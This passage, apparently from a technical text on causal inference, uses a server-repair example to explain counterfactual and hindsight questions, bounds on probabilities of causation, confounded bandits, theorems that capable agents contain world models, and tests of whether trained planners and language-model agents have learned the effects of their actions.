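Raising p increases the reward when 10(2α − 1) exceeds 1, which happens when the predictor's accuracy, α, is above 0.55. The agent took one box above that threshold and two below it, the best choice in each case. Unlike other agents, it plans for the worst case among the models it considers possible, but this made no difference here because Aryal and colleagues gave it the rewards and the predictor's accuracy. The test therefore shows the benefit of comparing policies when the structure is known. An agent that had to discover the predictor's accuracy would need to try different policies and keep each one long enough for the predictor to respond.

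## Estimating what would have happened under another action

Some decisions depend on what would have happened in a case that is already over. Suppose operators waited instead of restarting a failed server, it stayed down, and the customer wants compensation. The company has to judge whether the server would have recovered if it had been restarted. An engineer who wants to credit restarts only with the recoveries they caused has to judge which of the restarted servers would have recovered anyway. A related question is about future outcomes. Someone inclined toward one of two options may ask how the other turns out for people with the same inclination.

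### What-if questions and hindsight questions

Schulte and Poupart distinguish two kinds of question about an action not taken. A what-if question is based on the situation and the action taken. For example, a player passed, and we ask what would have happened if they had shot. A hindsight question is also based on the result, such as the team failing to score after the pass.

In a hockey example, the chance of a goal is 1/2 when the coach sees a player shoot from close range and 1/4 when the coach orders the shot. If the coach instead sees a player near the goal hold back, the chance that the player would have scored by shooting is 0, because only unhealthy players hold back there and they never score. The three answers differ because the player's health is hidden from the coach.

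For a player who knows they are healthy, all three probabilities are 1/2. Schulte and Poupart prove a general version of this. If a learner conditions on every cause of the action, except noise that affects only the action, and on none of the action's effects, then the action actually taken gives no further information. The learner can therefore answer the what-if question with an ordinary conditional probability. An agent that learns from its own exploration usually meets this condition.

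Hindsight questions are harder even for that agent. Suppose a healthy player holds back near the goal and the team scores a moment later. The goalkeeper must be unwell, so a shot would certainly have gone in. But the recorded success rate for such shots is still one half, because it doesn't take the later goal into account. The player can't look up a more specific rate either, because no recorded moment includes both shooting and holding back.

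### Inferring the noise, changing the action, predicting

Pearl's method for answering both kinds of question needs a full structural causal model, including the effect of the noise. For the repair example, let u be a random number between 0 and 1 that measures how stubborn a fault is. The server recovers if u is below the recovery rate for the fault's severity and the action taken. For severe faults, the rate is 0.5 with a restart and 0.3 without one. For mild faults, it is 0.9 with a restart and 0.8 without one.

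The operators waited on a server and it stayed down. Nobody recorded how severe this particular fault was. Would a restart have worked?

1. **Infer the noise.** Of a thousand faults, 150 stay down after a wait, 70 of them severe and 80 mild. If this fault was severe, u must be between 0.3 and 1, and if it was mild, between 0.8 and 1.
2. **Change the action.** Replace the operators' equation with "action ← restart" and keep everything inferred in the first step.
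3. **Predict.** A severe fault now recovers if u is below 0.5, which has probability 0.2/0.7. A mild one recovers if u is below 0.9, which has probability 0.1/0.2. That makes 20 of the 70 severe faults and 40 of the 80 mild ones, or 60 out of 150.

The answer is 0.40. It differs from the answers to two similar questions:

| What the engineer knows about the case | Probability that a restart would work |
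|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 |
| The operators waited | 0.82 |
| The operators waited and the server stayed down | 0.40 |

The operators mostly waited on mild faults, so learning that they waited raises the probability. If we also learn that waiting failed, the probability falls, because the fault was probably a stubborn one.

The first two figures follow from the log and a randomised trial. The third also depends on the assumption that one quality, stubbornness, decides what happens under either action. The faults a restart cures might instead tend to be the ones that do not clear up by themselves. We can model this by keeping the rule for restarts but assuming that a server recovers after a wait if u is *above* 0.7 for a severe fault or above 0.2 for a mild one. All the recovery rates stay the same, so we could not tell the two models apart using any log or trial. But a server that stayed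 down with a severe fault now has u below 0.7, so a restart would have worked with probability 0.5/0.7, and a restart would have worked for every server that stayed down with a mild fault. The third figure rises to 130 out of 150, or 0.87.

### How many faults does a restart really fix?

The same gap appears in the question of what share of all faults would clear up after a restart but not after a wait.

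Assume a trial so large that it gives the two recovery rates exactly, 0.70 and 0.55. Let b be the share of faults that only a restart would fix, h the share that only waiting would fix, and c the share that either would fix. The trial shows that b + c = 0.70 and h + c = 0.55, so b − h = 0.15. Since h cannot be negative, b is at least 0.15. It also cannot exceed 0.45, the share that waiting fails to fix. Both extremes fit the trial:

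| What would fix the fault | Fewest helped by a restart | Most helped by a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Either action | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Only a restart | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Only waiting | 0 | 0.30 |
| Neither | 0.30 | 0 |

In the first population a restart never does any harm. In the second, 30% of all faults would clear up if left alone but not after a restart. The general formula is

$$\max\bigl[0,\;P(Y(r)=1)-P(Y(w)=1)\bigr]\;\le\; b\;\le\;\min\bigl[P(Y(r)=1),\;P(Y(w)=0)\bigr]$$

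where r is a restart and w a wait. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper they first published in 2000, show that nobody can tighten these bounds without further data or assumptions. Several additions help:

- **The operators' log.** A server that the operators restarted and that stayed down is not one that a restart fixes, and a server that recovered after a wait did not need one. Only the 290 recoveries after a restart and the 150 failures after a wait are left, so b is at most 0.44. For this log the gain is tiny.
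- **Severity.** If the trial recorded severity, the formula gives 0.2 to 0.5 for severe faults and 0.1 to 0.2 for mild ones, which averages to a range of 0.15 to 0.35. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derives narrower bounds from such recorded variables.
- **Part of the causal diagram.** *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the range by excluding joint distributions of the potential outcomes that conflict with whatever the analyst knows about the structure.
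- **An action that always works or always fails.** If waiting never worked, every recovery after a restart would be due to the restart, and b would simply be the recovery rate.
- **No harm.** If a restart never ruins a server that waiting would have saved, h is 0 and b is exactly 0.15. Statisticians call this assumption monotonicity.

Data can refute the last assumption but not confirm it. If restarts never do harm, the recovery rate under the operators' own mixture of restarting and waiting must lie between the rate for always waiting (0.55) and the rate for always restarting (0.70). It is 0.64, so the assumption passes this test, but the second population in the table would pass it too.

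### Credit for a past recovery

Tian and Pearl apply the same method to single events. The probability of necessity is the probability that a result would not have occurred without the action, given that both occurred. For the 290 servers that recovered after the operators restarted them, it is the fraction that would not have recovered without the restart.

According to the trial, waiting on all thousand faults would have produced 550 recoveries. The 500 servers that operators left alone account for 350 of them, so the 500 that they restarted would have produced 200 without a restart. With the restart, they produced 290. At least 90 of those 290 therefore needed the restart, so the probability of necessity is at least 0.31. It could be as high as 1, because 300 of the restarted servers would have stayed down without a restart, and these could include all 290 that recovered. If restarts never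 prevent a recovery, the probability is 0.31.

A common shortcut uses only the log and computes one minus the ratio of the recovery rate without the action to the rate with it. Here that gives 1 − 0.70/0.58, which is negative, so restarts would get no credit. The shortcut is valid only if there is no confounding and the action never does harm. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used a related rule, holding a defendant responsible if exposure more than doubles the risk of a disease. Without confounding, an exposure that meets this threshold was more likely than not necessary for the disease. They call the rule conservative because the true probability may be higher than the shortcut's estimate.

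### A casino that exploits its customers' habits

What-if questions can also matter before an action, if the person choosing treats their own inclination as information. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) argue this in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, using an invented casino as an example. A bandit problem, named after slot machines, is a repeated choice among options with unknown payouts.

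The casino has two machines. Which one a gambler is drawn to depends on whether they are drunk and whether the lights are blinking, but gamblers don't know this about themselves. The machines can detect both facts, and they adjust the chance of winning accordingly. The four situations are equally common:

| Gambler | Lights | Drawn to | Machine 1 pays | Machine 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | Machine 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
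| Sober | Blinking | Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | Off | Machine 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk | Blinking | Machine 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The law requires gambling machines to pay out at least 30% of the time. When inspectors assign recruited gamblers to machines at random, each machine pays exactly 30% of the time. Among ordinary customers, each machine pays only 15% of the time, because customers choose the machine whose payout rate has just dropped for them.

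Neither average helps a gambler choose, since both put the machines level. Standard bandit algorithms, which estimate the randomised payouts, did no better than a coin toss in the simulations. The useful comparison is among gamblers who feel the same pull:

| | Plays machine 1 | Plays machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn to machine 1 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Drawn to machine 2 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

A gambler should notice which machine they are about to play and then play the other one. This triples their winnings compared with following their inclination, and beats random play by half. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl propose choosing the action a that maximises

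$$\mathbb E\bigl[\,Y(a)\mid \text{intended action}=x\,\bigr]$$

For two actions, the customers' records and the inspectors' trial are enough to calculate this, even if nobody in the trial recorded an intention. The course notes *Probabilistic Counterfactuals*, by Andrew Forney, use the same subtraction that gave 0.82 in the repair example. Half of all gamblers are drawn to each machine, so for machine 2,

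$$P(Y(2)=1\mid \text{drawn to }1)=\frac{0.30-0.15\times0.5}{0.5}=0.45$$

With three machines the subtraction doesn't work, because the trial's average for machine 3 mixes two unknown rates, one for gamblers drawn to machine 1 and one for those drawn to machine 2. Researchers can instead interrupt people just before they act, record what they were about to do, and then assign the action at random. A medical trial could do this by asking doctors which treatment they would have chosen for each patient.

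Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 plays each and measured regret against a player who could see both hidden facts. In a second casino, machine 1 does better in customers' records (0.40 against 0.15), but machine 2 does slightly better in the randomised trial (0.375 against 0.35). The best policy is again to play the machine one is not inclined to choose, so neither machine is best for everyone.

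| Learner | Regret, first casino | Regret, second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the intended choice | 150 | 84 |
| Conditions on the intended choice | 11 | 13 |
| Also starts from customers' records and leans towards the option in the lead | 1 | 5 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from recording the intention. The customers' records mainly spare the learner from having to test how poor the results are when it follows its inclinations. The simulations use an environment designed to make habitual choices do badly, so they show how large the effect can be but not how often it occurs.

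### Whether agents know the causes of their own actions

Schulte and Poupart's argument that online learning is unconfounded assumes that an agent is aware of what causes its own actions, but the gamblers are not. If a gambler kept a diary of their natural play, it would contain only their own experience, yet estimates based on it would be wrong about what each machine would pay if the gambler chose at random. Bareinboim and colleagues' introduction to causal reinforcement learning cites cognitive science research suggesting that people often act without knowing why.

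However, the gambler only needs to notice the inclination, not discover its hidden causes, because drunkenness and lights affect the natural choice only through that inclination. Conditioning on it is back-door adjustment, with the intended action in place of severity. The intended action played the same role in the FuzzyBear models, as did the craving in the tickle defence.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the best policy with access to the intention is never worse than the best one without it, since a policy can ignore the intention. The two are equally good if no hidden factor influences both the intention and the outcome. The casino example shows that when some causes of an action are missing from the data, a record of the intention can stand in for them. If a program computes its choice from recorded inputs, the intention adds nothing to those inputs, so the example does not refute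 Schulte and Poupart's claim about software.

Intentions are more valuable when a planner works alongside people who see more than it does. In the repair example, the planner could ask the operator what they would do before it acts:

| Operator would | Recovery after a restart | Recovery after a wait | Effect of a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0.58 | 0.40 | +0.18 |
| Wait | 0.82 | 0.70 | +0.12 |

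Restarting is better in both rows, so if restarts have no downside, asking what the operator would do doesn't change the decision. But suppose each restart has a downside equivalent to 0.15 of a recovery. A planner that knows only the average effect then has no reason to prefer either action, while one that asks first would restart when the operator would and otherwise wait.

The method works only if intentions keep forming as they did in the data. A gambler who has learned to do the opposite of what they feel inclined to do may start to feel drawn to the other machine, and then it is unclear which inclination to reverse. Bareinboim and colleagues use the agent's last intention before acting, however often the agent has changed its mind. This defines the intention, but a person who expects to be overruled may still report something different from what they would have done.

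### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid thinks that decision-makers should not use claims about both potential outcomes of a single case. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), Dawid and Senn respond to Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl's proposal to judge medical treatments by their probabilities of benefiting and harming a patient. In an interview, *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid calls Pearl's approach to choosing whom to treat "utterly meaningless".

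The objection is partly about evidence, since nobody sees both outcomes for the same patient and no amount of data on other patients can show how the two are related. Dawid and Senn add that it makes sense to speak of both outcomes as already fixed only if the future is fully determined. Even then, they argue, predictions have to rest on the limited information people have.

Decisions also do not need such claims. Suppose a patient would recover with probability 0.49 if treated and 0.21 if not. Among patients like this one, the share who benefit could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.49, and the share harmed from 0 to 0.21. Whatever these shares are, treating all such patients leads to 49% recovering, and no other policy based on the same information does better. If there is not enough of the drug for everyone, doctors should give it first to the patients with the largest difference between the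 two probabilities. Any rule that leads to different choices means fewer recoveries, and Dawid and Senn find it hard to call such a rule ethical.

They also point out that, oddly, recording severity in a trial narrows the range for b even when the severity of the next fault is unknown. Recording it doesn't help choose between restarting and waiting on that fault, because averaging over the unknown severity gives 0.70 and 0.55 again.

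One reply, from Forney's notes, is that experimenters can measure some counterfactuals by recording what people intend to do and then randomising what they do. That is correct, and the 0.45 in the casino is one such counterfactual. But this conflicts with little that Dawid and Senn say, because they treat the intended treatment as an ordinary fact about the patient, observed before the decision, and do not object to conditioning on such facts. The dispute is about quantities like b and about hindsight questions, for which no experiment can supply the missing outcome.

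Defenders of b can also deny that recoveries are all that matters. Many people think that ruining a server that would have recovered is worse than failing to save one. Suppose a company counts each ruined server as twice as bad as a saved server is good. The net value of restarting instead of waiting is then

$$b-2h = b-2(b-0.15)=0.30-b$$

This is positive if b is 0.15 and negative if it is 0.45, so the right choice depends on a number that the trial cannot determine. Dawid and Senn's answer still applies, because a company that waits for this reason gives up 15 recoveries in every hundred faults to avoid a harm that may not exist.

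Their argument about maximising recoveries is less relevant to responsibility for a past case, because there is no longer an action to choose for that server. A court or a company may still have to decide who pays. Bounds can sometimes settle this, since a lower bound above one half supports "more likely than not" without any assumption about how the two outcomes are related. They don't settle it for the customer whose server stayed down while the operators waited, because the probability that a restart would have worked could be anywhere between 0.40 and 0.87, the extremes given by the two noise models above.

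## Testing whether a trained planner has learned effects

Two data centres can produce the same fault log even if restarting helps in one and waiting is better in the other, so a planner's accuracy on its log doesn't show whether it has learned the effects of its actions. An engineer who receives a trained planner can instead check how well it performs when conditions or goals change, and several theorems since 2024 establish what good performance under such changes proves. The engineer can also test the planner's predictions directly, which is usually easier than checking that a theorem applies.

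### Success under changed conditions

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it chooses well under a large enough set of shifts. A shift is an intervention on the environment, such as making every fault severe. The theorem's set contains every intervention that changes a variable according to that variable's own value alone, and every random mixture of these interventions. The agent receives a description of each shift and returns a policy for it.

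If all these policies are optimal, then in almost every environment they determine the causal diagram and the probabilities of the variables that influence the utility. If each policy has a regret of at most δ, they determine an approximate model P′ with

$$|P'(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i) - P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)| \le \gamma(\delta)$$

where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. The approximate model may leave out weak causal links. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, explains why one would expect this. To keep the utility high despite disturbances, an agent has to allow for whatever directly influences the utility, then for whatever influences those things, and so on upstream.

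The proof recovers the model by finding the shifts at which the agent's choice changes. In the repair example, suppose each restart carries a penalty equal to 0.16 of a recovery. Restarting is then better by 0.04 for a severe fault and worse by 0.06 for a mild one, so a planner that can't observe severity should restart only if more than 60% of faults are severe. Suppose an experimenter makes a randomly chosen share λ of all faults severe, tells the planner the value of λ, and raises it from zero. If the planner begins restarting when λ passes 0.2, the natural share p of severe faults satisfies p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.6, so p = 0.5. An experimenter who knows the value of each action at each severity can therefore learn how common severe faults are from the planner's choices alone. A planner with a regret of up to 0.002 could switch anywhere between λ = 0.16 and λ = 0.24, which would put the estimate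 of p between 0.47 and 0.52.

Shifts can also reveal the direction of a causal link. If severity normally determines an alarm's colour and the experimenter sets the alarm to red in every case, the best policy ignores the colour. If the experimenter instead changes a cause of severity, such as the server's temperature, the best policy uses the new value.

The theorem requires that the best policy depend on the environment's probabilities. If restarts carry no penalty, restarting is best at both severities. A planner that always restarts then has no regret regardless of how many faults are severe, so severity cannot be inferred from its choices.

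Richens and Everitt also assume that the decision does not influence any other variable that affects the utility. An image classifier meets this condition, but most planners don't, because their actions change the state in which they act next. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which affects the traffic around it by taking up space in a lane. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that in such tasks too, agents able to adapt to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model.

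### Success at varied goals

An agent may also face one environment and many goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent competent at goals with several steps must contain a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. They assume a finite environment with fixed transition probabilities, where the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines each transition probability P with an error of at most

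$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If P is 0.7 and the agent is optimal for goals with up to 101 sub-goals, the bound is 0.065. If the agent succeeds half as often as it could, the bound rises only to 0.092. Rare events are harder to recover. For P = 0.01, the bound for the optimal agent is 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself.

To extract the model, Richens and colleagues give the agent goals that make it choose between two incompatible results. In a simplified version, an agent has to restart 100 servers. It must either press button A first and then see at most k servers recover, or press button B first and then see more than k recover. Its choice shows which result it treats as more likely. If a perfect agent switches from B to A at about 70 as k rises from 0 to 100, the recovery rate must be about 0.7. An imperfect agent may press the wrong button when the two results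 are almost equally likely, which happens only when k is within a few standard deviations of the switch. With n restarts, the standard deviation of the fraction that recover is proportional to 1/√n, which is why the bound contains a square root.

The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the next state. Such an agent needs to rank its actions, and many different probabilities produce the same ranking. For example, restarting is the better action whether the recovery rates are 0.70 and 0.55 or 0.07 and 0.05. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals puts no useful bound on any transition probability.

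They tested the extraction in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's bound did not apply, yet the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a related theorem for agents that choose partly at random and have low regret only on average over a set of test goals.

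The recovered probabilities are interventional estimates, since no hidden cause can confound them when the agent sees the whole state. But when two variables change in the same step, the probabilities don't show whether one caused the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* points out that even exact transition probabilities don't settle what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

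### What an agent must remember

These theorems assume that the agent receives its goal or a description of the shift. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that enters one of several environments without knowing which. Suppose it may be in the data centre with hidden severity, where it should restart, or in the coin-toss data centre, where it should wait. A new fault looks the same in both, so an agent that does well in both must have different memories in each when the fault occurs, perhaps of how its earlier restarts turned out.

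Yamin and colleagues measure the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It must be at least

$$1-\eta_1-\eta_2, \qquad \eta_i=\frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_i}\,\Delta}$$

Here ε is the agent's largest loss compared with the best policy, ρ is the lowest probability that a good policy reaches the critical state, γ is the discount factor, tᵢ is the time of arrival in environment i, and Δ is the loss from taking the wrong action there. If the agent always reaches the fault, discounting is negligible, the wrong action loses 0.12 and the agent loses at most 0.012, then each η is 0.1 and the distance is at least 0.8.

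Telling two environments apart does not require a full model of either. Yamin and colleagues prove that if memory is sufficient to predict the value of each action for a rich set of additional goals, it also contains an approximate transition model. Each of these goals tests a prediction about the next state.

### Why the theorems do not certify a trained planner

To use any of these theorems, an engineer has to show that the planner meets the theorem's premises. Benchmarks cover a small part of the shifts or goals involved, and a planner can score well on average while failing completely on some of them. Regret is also hard to measure outside a simulation, because nobody knows how well the best policy would do. The theorem about goals assumes there are no hidden causes, so it can't show that a planner trained on the repair log is free of confounding.

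The theorems also concern information that an outsider could extract from the policy. Richens and colleagues say their result doesn't show that the agent uses the model for planning. An agent could choose well by habit while a separate world model, trained on confounded logs, wrongly predicts the outcomes of actions the agent has never taken. An agent with a good model can also plan badly and fail the competence test.

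Interpretability researchers instead find activations inside the network that correspond to states of the environment, alter them, and check whether the agent acts as though the state had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that this test may be circular, because expecting the agent to respond sensibly to such alterations comes close to assuming that it has a causal model.

### Comparing predictions with randomised outcomes

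The most direct test is to choose the action at random in some real cases and compare the results with the planner's predictions. The planner trained on the repair log without severity predicts that restarting will do worse than waiting by 0.12, but it actually does better by 0.15. With 50 restarts and 50 waits, the standard error of the observed difference is about 0.10, so the prediction would typically be off by almost three standard errors. A test on 100 faults would therefore usually reveal the error, but would often be too small to show that restarting is better.

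The engineer should compare the recovery rate for each action, because an overall error score can hide a reversed ranking. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) splits a predictor's squared error under intervention into unavoidable noise and the squared gap between its prediction and the true interventional average. For the repair planner, the gaps are 0.12 and 0.15, which add only 0.014 and 0.023 to the squared error. The planner's average squared error is 0.227 on the log and 0.247 in the trial, where a planner with the correct rates would score 0.229. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that the planner had passed.

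Researchers can check a score on predictors of known quality before relying on it. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) does this with the true dynamics, a predictor that always gives the average, and one with its sign reversed. It also multiplies some variables by 100 to test whether the choice of units affects the score.

### Changing the behaviour policy

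When a trial is impossible, records from people who chose differently may help. The effect of an action doesn't depend on who made the earlier choices, so a model that has learned effects should give the same predictions after retraining on another group's records. Applied to the eager and cautious shifts of operators from the instrument example, the test gives these predictions when severity is missing:

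| Source of the training data | Restart | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Both shifts together | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Eager shift | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Cautious shift | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Coin toss | 0.70 | 0.55 |

Both shifts receive the same mix of faults, so the predictions should match. With 5,000 faults per shift, the gap of 0.05 for restarting is more than three standard errors, which is strong evidence that something unrecorded influenced the operators. But the test doesn't reveal the right answer, and waiting still looks better in both shifts' records.

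Agreement between groups is weaker evidence than disagreement. If both shifts restarted 80% of severe faults and 20% of mild ones, their records would give the same biased predictions. Disagreement can also have other causes, such as a different mix of faults or a different way of restarting servers.

A harder version also changes the environment. In one test, *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* trains a model on a two-agent navigation task and then has it predict an adversarial version in which the coupling between the agents is flipped.

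### Trying unseen combinations of actions

A model that has learned how each part of a system works should be able to predict what happens when two actions occur together for the first time. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) tested this in seven simulated systems, five with 10 variables and two with 20. The training data came from 10,000 steps, and at about half of them the simulator set one randomly chosen variable to a random value. The planner then chose among actions that set one variable, as in training, or two at once. It simulated each action for three steps and rejected any that it predicted would push a safety variable past a limit. If no action remained, it did nothing.

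The causal model had a small network for each variable and learned which other variables fed into it. When an action set a variable, it replaced that variable's network. Madapathi compared this model with three that had no such structure: a variational autoencoder, a recurrent model in the style of the Dreamer planners, and a small transformer. The table scales the rate of safety violations so that 0 is the rate with the true equations and 1 is the rate for a planner that models actions as changing nothing.

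| Model | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set | 20 variables, one set | 20 variables, two set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Best unstructured model | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Causal, learned variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The difference between 0.25 and 0.31 is within the noise, since the causal model was safer in only 8 of 15 paired runs. The result for unseen pairs of actions is clearer because the causal model was safer than each unstructured model in at least 13 of 15 runs. The figures for 20 variables come from only two systems.

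Causal structure made results worse when the model had to learn its own variables. In that case, an action on the third observed variable changed the third learned variable, which could represent something else. In the 10-variable systems, this model's one-step prediction error was close to that of the unstructured models, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. When Madapathi overwrote the observed variable directly, excess violations fell from 0.68 to 0.34. This correction also helped the unstructured models, and the table includes it where it gave the best result.

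Madapathi withdrew a claim, made in an earlier version of the study, of a 36-fold improvement in safety. The causal model in that version had learned a graph with no links. Because the true graph had eight links, the model had eight errors, which Madapathi had taken as a sign of precise learning. The test measured only whether setting a variable would give it the chosen value, and the unsafe values lay outside the range in the training data. When those values were moved inside the range, the transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%. A test of effects therefore has to include outcomes that the action influences indirectly, and values that every model has had a chance to learn.

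Even the new study provides little evidence about confounding, because the simulator set variables at random and the models received a noisy copy of every variable. Madapathi also notes that the simulated systems had the same form as the causal model, which gave that model an advantage.

### Checking outcomes that the action cannot affect

The fourth test uses an outcome that the action could not have changed, such as an earlier event. Suppose the alarm from the proxy example, which is red for 80% of severe faults and 20% of mild ones, goes off before the operators act. A model that predicts the alarm's colour from the action alone will give red a probability of 0.68 if the operators restarted the server and 0.32 if they waited. Restarting a server can't change an earlier alarm, so the 36-point gap must come from differences between the servers that operators restarted and those they didn't.

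If the model takes other recorded variables as inputs, the engineer should include them and leave out only the alarm. Any gap that remains suggests that those variables don't account for everything that influenced the operators, but its size doesn't show how biased the estimated effect on recovery is. The absence of a gap is reassuring only if the control outcome depends on the suspected hidden cause. The day's weather doesn't depend on it, so it would pass the test in any of the data centres.

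### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

A planner can also learn to find effects for itself. In 2023, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to imitate experts who experimented to discover which variables affected which, then used what they found to reach a goal. The agents never acted during training. When they could act at test time, they experimented and used causal links that were absent from the training data. Lampinen and colleagues also found that language models could follow such a strategy after reading a few worked examples with explanations.

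The result is compatible with the limits on passive data because the agents found the new links through their own interventions. The result also depends on what the experts knew. If an expert already knows where the prize is and opens the right box at once, an imitator learns to act as if it knew too, a form of self-delusion, instead of learning how to look. The memory theorem of Yamin and colleagues applies to these agents because they can use the results of an experiment only if they retain them until they have to choose. Later work on language models has examined two parts of the strategy separately: acting on causal knowledge and working out a causal structure.

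### Causal world models for language-model agents

Song and Cai study agents that work with several connected modules, such as the payment and delivery systems of a shop. Their method, Causal Compose, looks through records for cases where an action in one module preceded a change in another, builds a causal diagram from them, and uses it to check the language model's proposed actions. They compare success rates on household tasks described in text (ALFWorld) and on customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline (τ-bench):

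| World model | Household | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 38.1% | 18.2% |
| Learned from sequences of events | 37.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| True causal diagram | 42.5% | 52.4% | 23.8% |
| Causal Compose | 49.6% | 54.9% | 39.1% |

Causal Compose scores highest throughout, even against agents that have the true causal diagram, so its advantage can't come from a better diagram. On the 134 household tasks, agents with the true diagram succeeded on just one more task than agents with no world model. In one customer-service test, highlighting the current goal raised success from 45% to 75% with the same true diagram. Task success therefore doesn't measure how well an agent predicts effects.

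The comparisons are also imprecise. If each agent tried each household task once, the standard error of a difference would be about 6 points, while the lead over the agent with no world model is about 8 points. Song and Cai report no confidence intervals for these scores. They don't name the language model either, so it is unclear whether a newer one would benefit as much.

Their simulations isolate confounding better. As they increased a hidden factor's influence, the squared error of the model trained on sequences rose from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true causal structure stayed near 0.040. In another simulation, the sequence-trained model's disadvantage grew from 1.3 to 4.8 as the predictions extended further ahead.

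Finding the right structure in real records is harder. Causal Compose treats the actions in its records as similar to interventions, which is safe only if no unrecorded factor influenced both the action and the result. It keeps a proposed link after a single successful check, and its theorem limits the chance of missing a true link but not the chance of keeping a false one. If a false link has a 1% chance of passing each check, it has a 95% chance of passing at least one of 300 independent checks.

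### Language models' causal discovery

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, ask whether language models can work out causal structure from statements about correlations. Each question in the Corr2Cause benchmark lists which variables are correlated or independent and proposes a causal relation, and the model has to judge whether the relation follows. In the loop that Roy and Parbhoo propose, the language model first suggests several causal diagrams. A separate program then asks it questions such as whether C would change if someone set A, and updates the probability of each diagram after every answer. The scores below are F1 scores, which count both missed relations and false ones, with 100 as the maximum:

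| Language model | Direct question | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26.8 | 72.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 27.4 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30.1 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 32.8 | 92.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 34.2 | 93.2 |

Llama-3.3-70B scored 85.7 with the loop, while GPT-4 scored 29.1 on direct questions in earlier work. LLaMA-7B scored 92.0 after training on about 206,000 examples, but models trained this way fail when only the variable names change.

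The language model answers each of the loop's questions from the same list of correlations, so the loop can improve its reasoning without adding any evidence about the world. Roy and Parbhoo call these questions interventions, but nobody sets a variable and observes the result. The missing evidence matters when two diagrams imply the same correlations and independences. In both A → B → C and A ← B → C, A and C are correlated but independent given B. Roy and Parbhoo wrongly state that observational data can distinguish such a pair. Setting A in a real experiment would distinguish them, because C would change only in the first.

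The gain on Corr2Cause is still large. Some of it may come from extra computation, since the loop can run for 20 rounds with three votes in each. A fairer comparison would allow as many attempts at asking the question directly.

A second benchmark with up to 24 variables provides weaker evidence. The correct answer to every question is no, so a program that always rejects the proposed relation would score 100%. Roy and Parbhoo also give two different average accuracies for GLM-5.1 on it, 83.2% and 86.0%.

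Newer systems may not score as low on direct questions. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the 2026 comparison leaves out the strongest current models. A more capable model might solve the puzzles without a loop, because the answers follow from the listed correlations. It would still need an experiment or further causal assumptions to choose between two diagrams that imply the same correlations.

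## Judging how objective the estimates are

A randomised trial can show that restarting would repair 70% of faulty servers, so that a planner's estimate of 58% is wrong. This makes 0.70 look like an objective fact about restarts. But calling such an estimate objective can mean at least four things:

- There is a fact that the estimate can get wrong.
- Agents with the same data and assumptions arrive at the same estimate.
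- The estimate does not change with the information or variables an agent uses.
- The causal relation it describes does not depend on any agent's standpoint.

The 0.70 estimate could be wrong, and careful engineers can agree on it, but they revise it once they learn how severe a fault is. Philosophers disagree about whether causation itself depends on agents.

### Beliefs about effects and the effects themselves

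The estimate of 0.70 is a claim about this data centre's faults that a trial could refute. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses both estimates of this kind and the agent's own probabilities, which instead express its degrees of belief.

In David Lewis's and Brian Skyrms's versions of causal decision theory, the agent spreads her credences, or degrees of belief, over hypotheses about how outcomes depend on her acts. A hypothesis may specify what each act would lead to, or it may give each outcome an objective chance. In 1980, Lewis linked credence to objective chance with a rule he named the Principal Principle. Under this rule, if an agent knows that a server has a 70% chance of recovering, and has no inside information about whether it will, her credence that it will recover should be 0.70.

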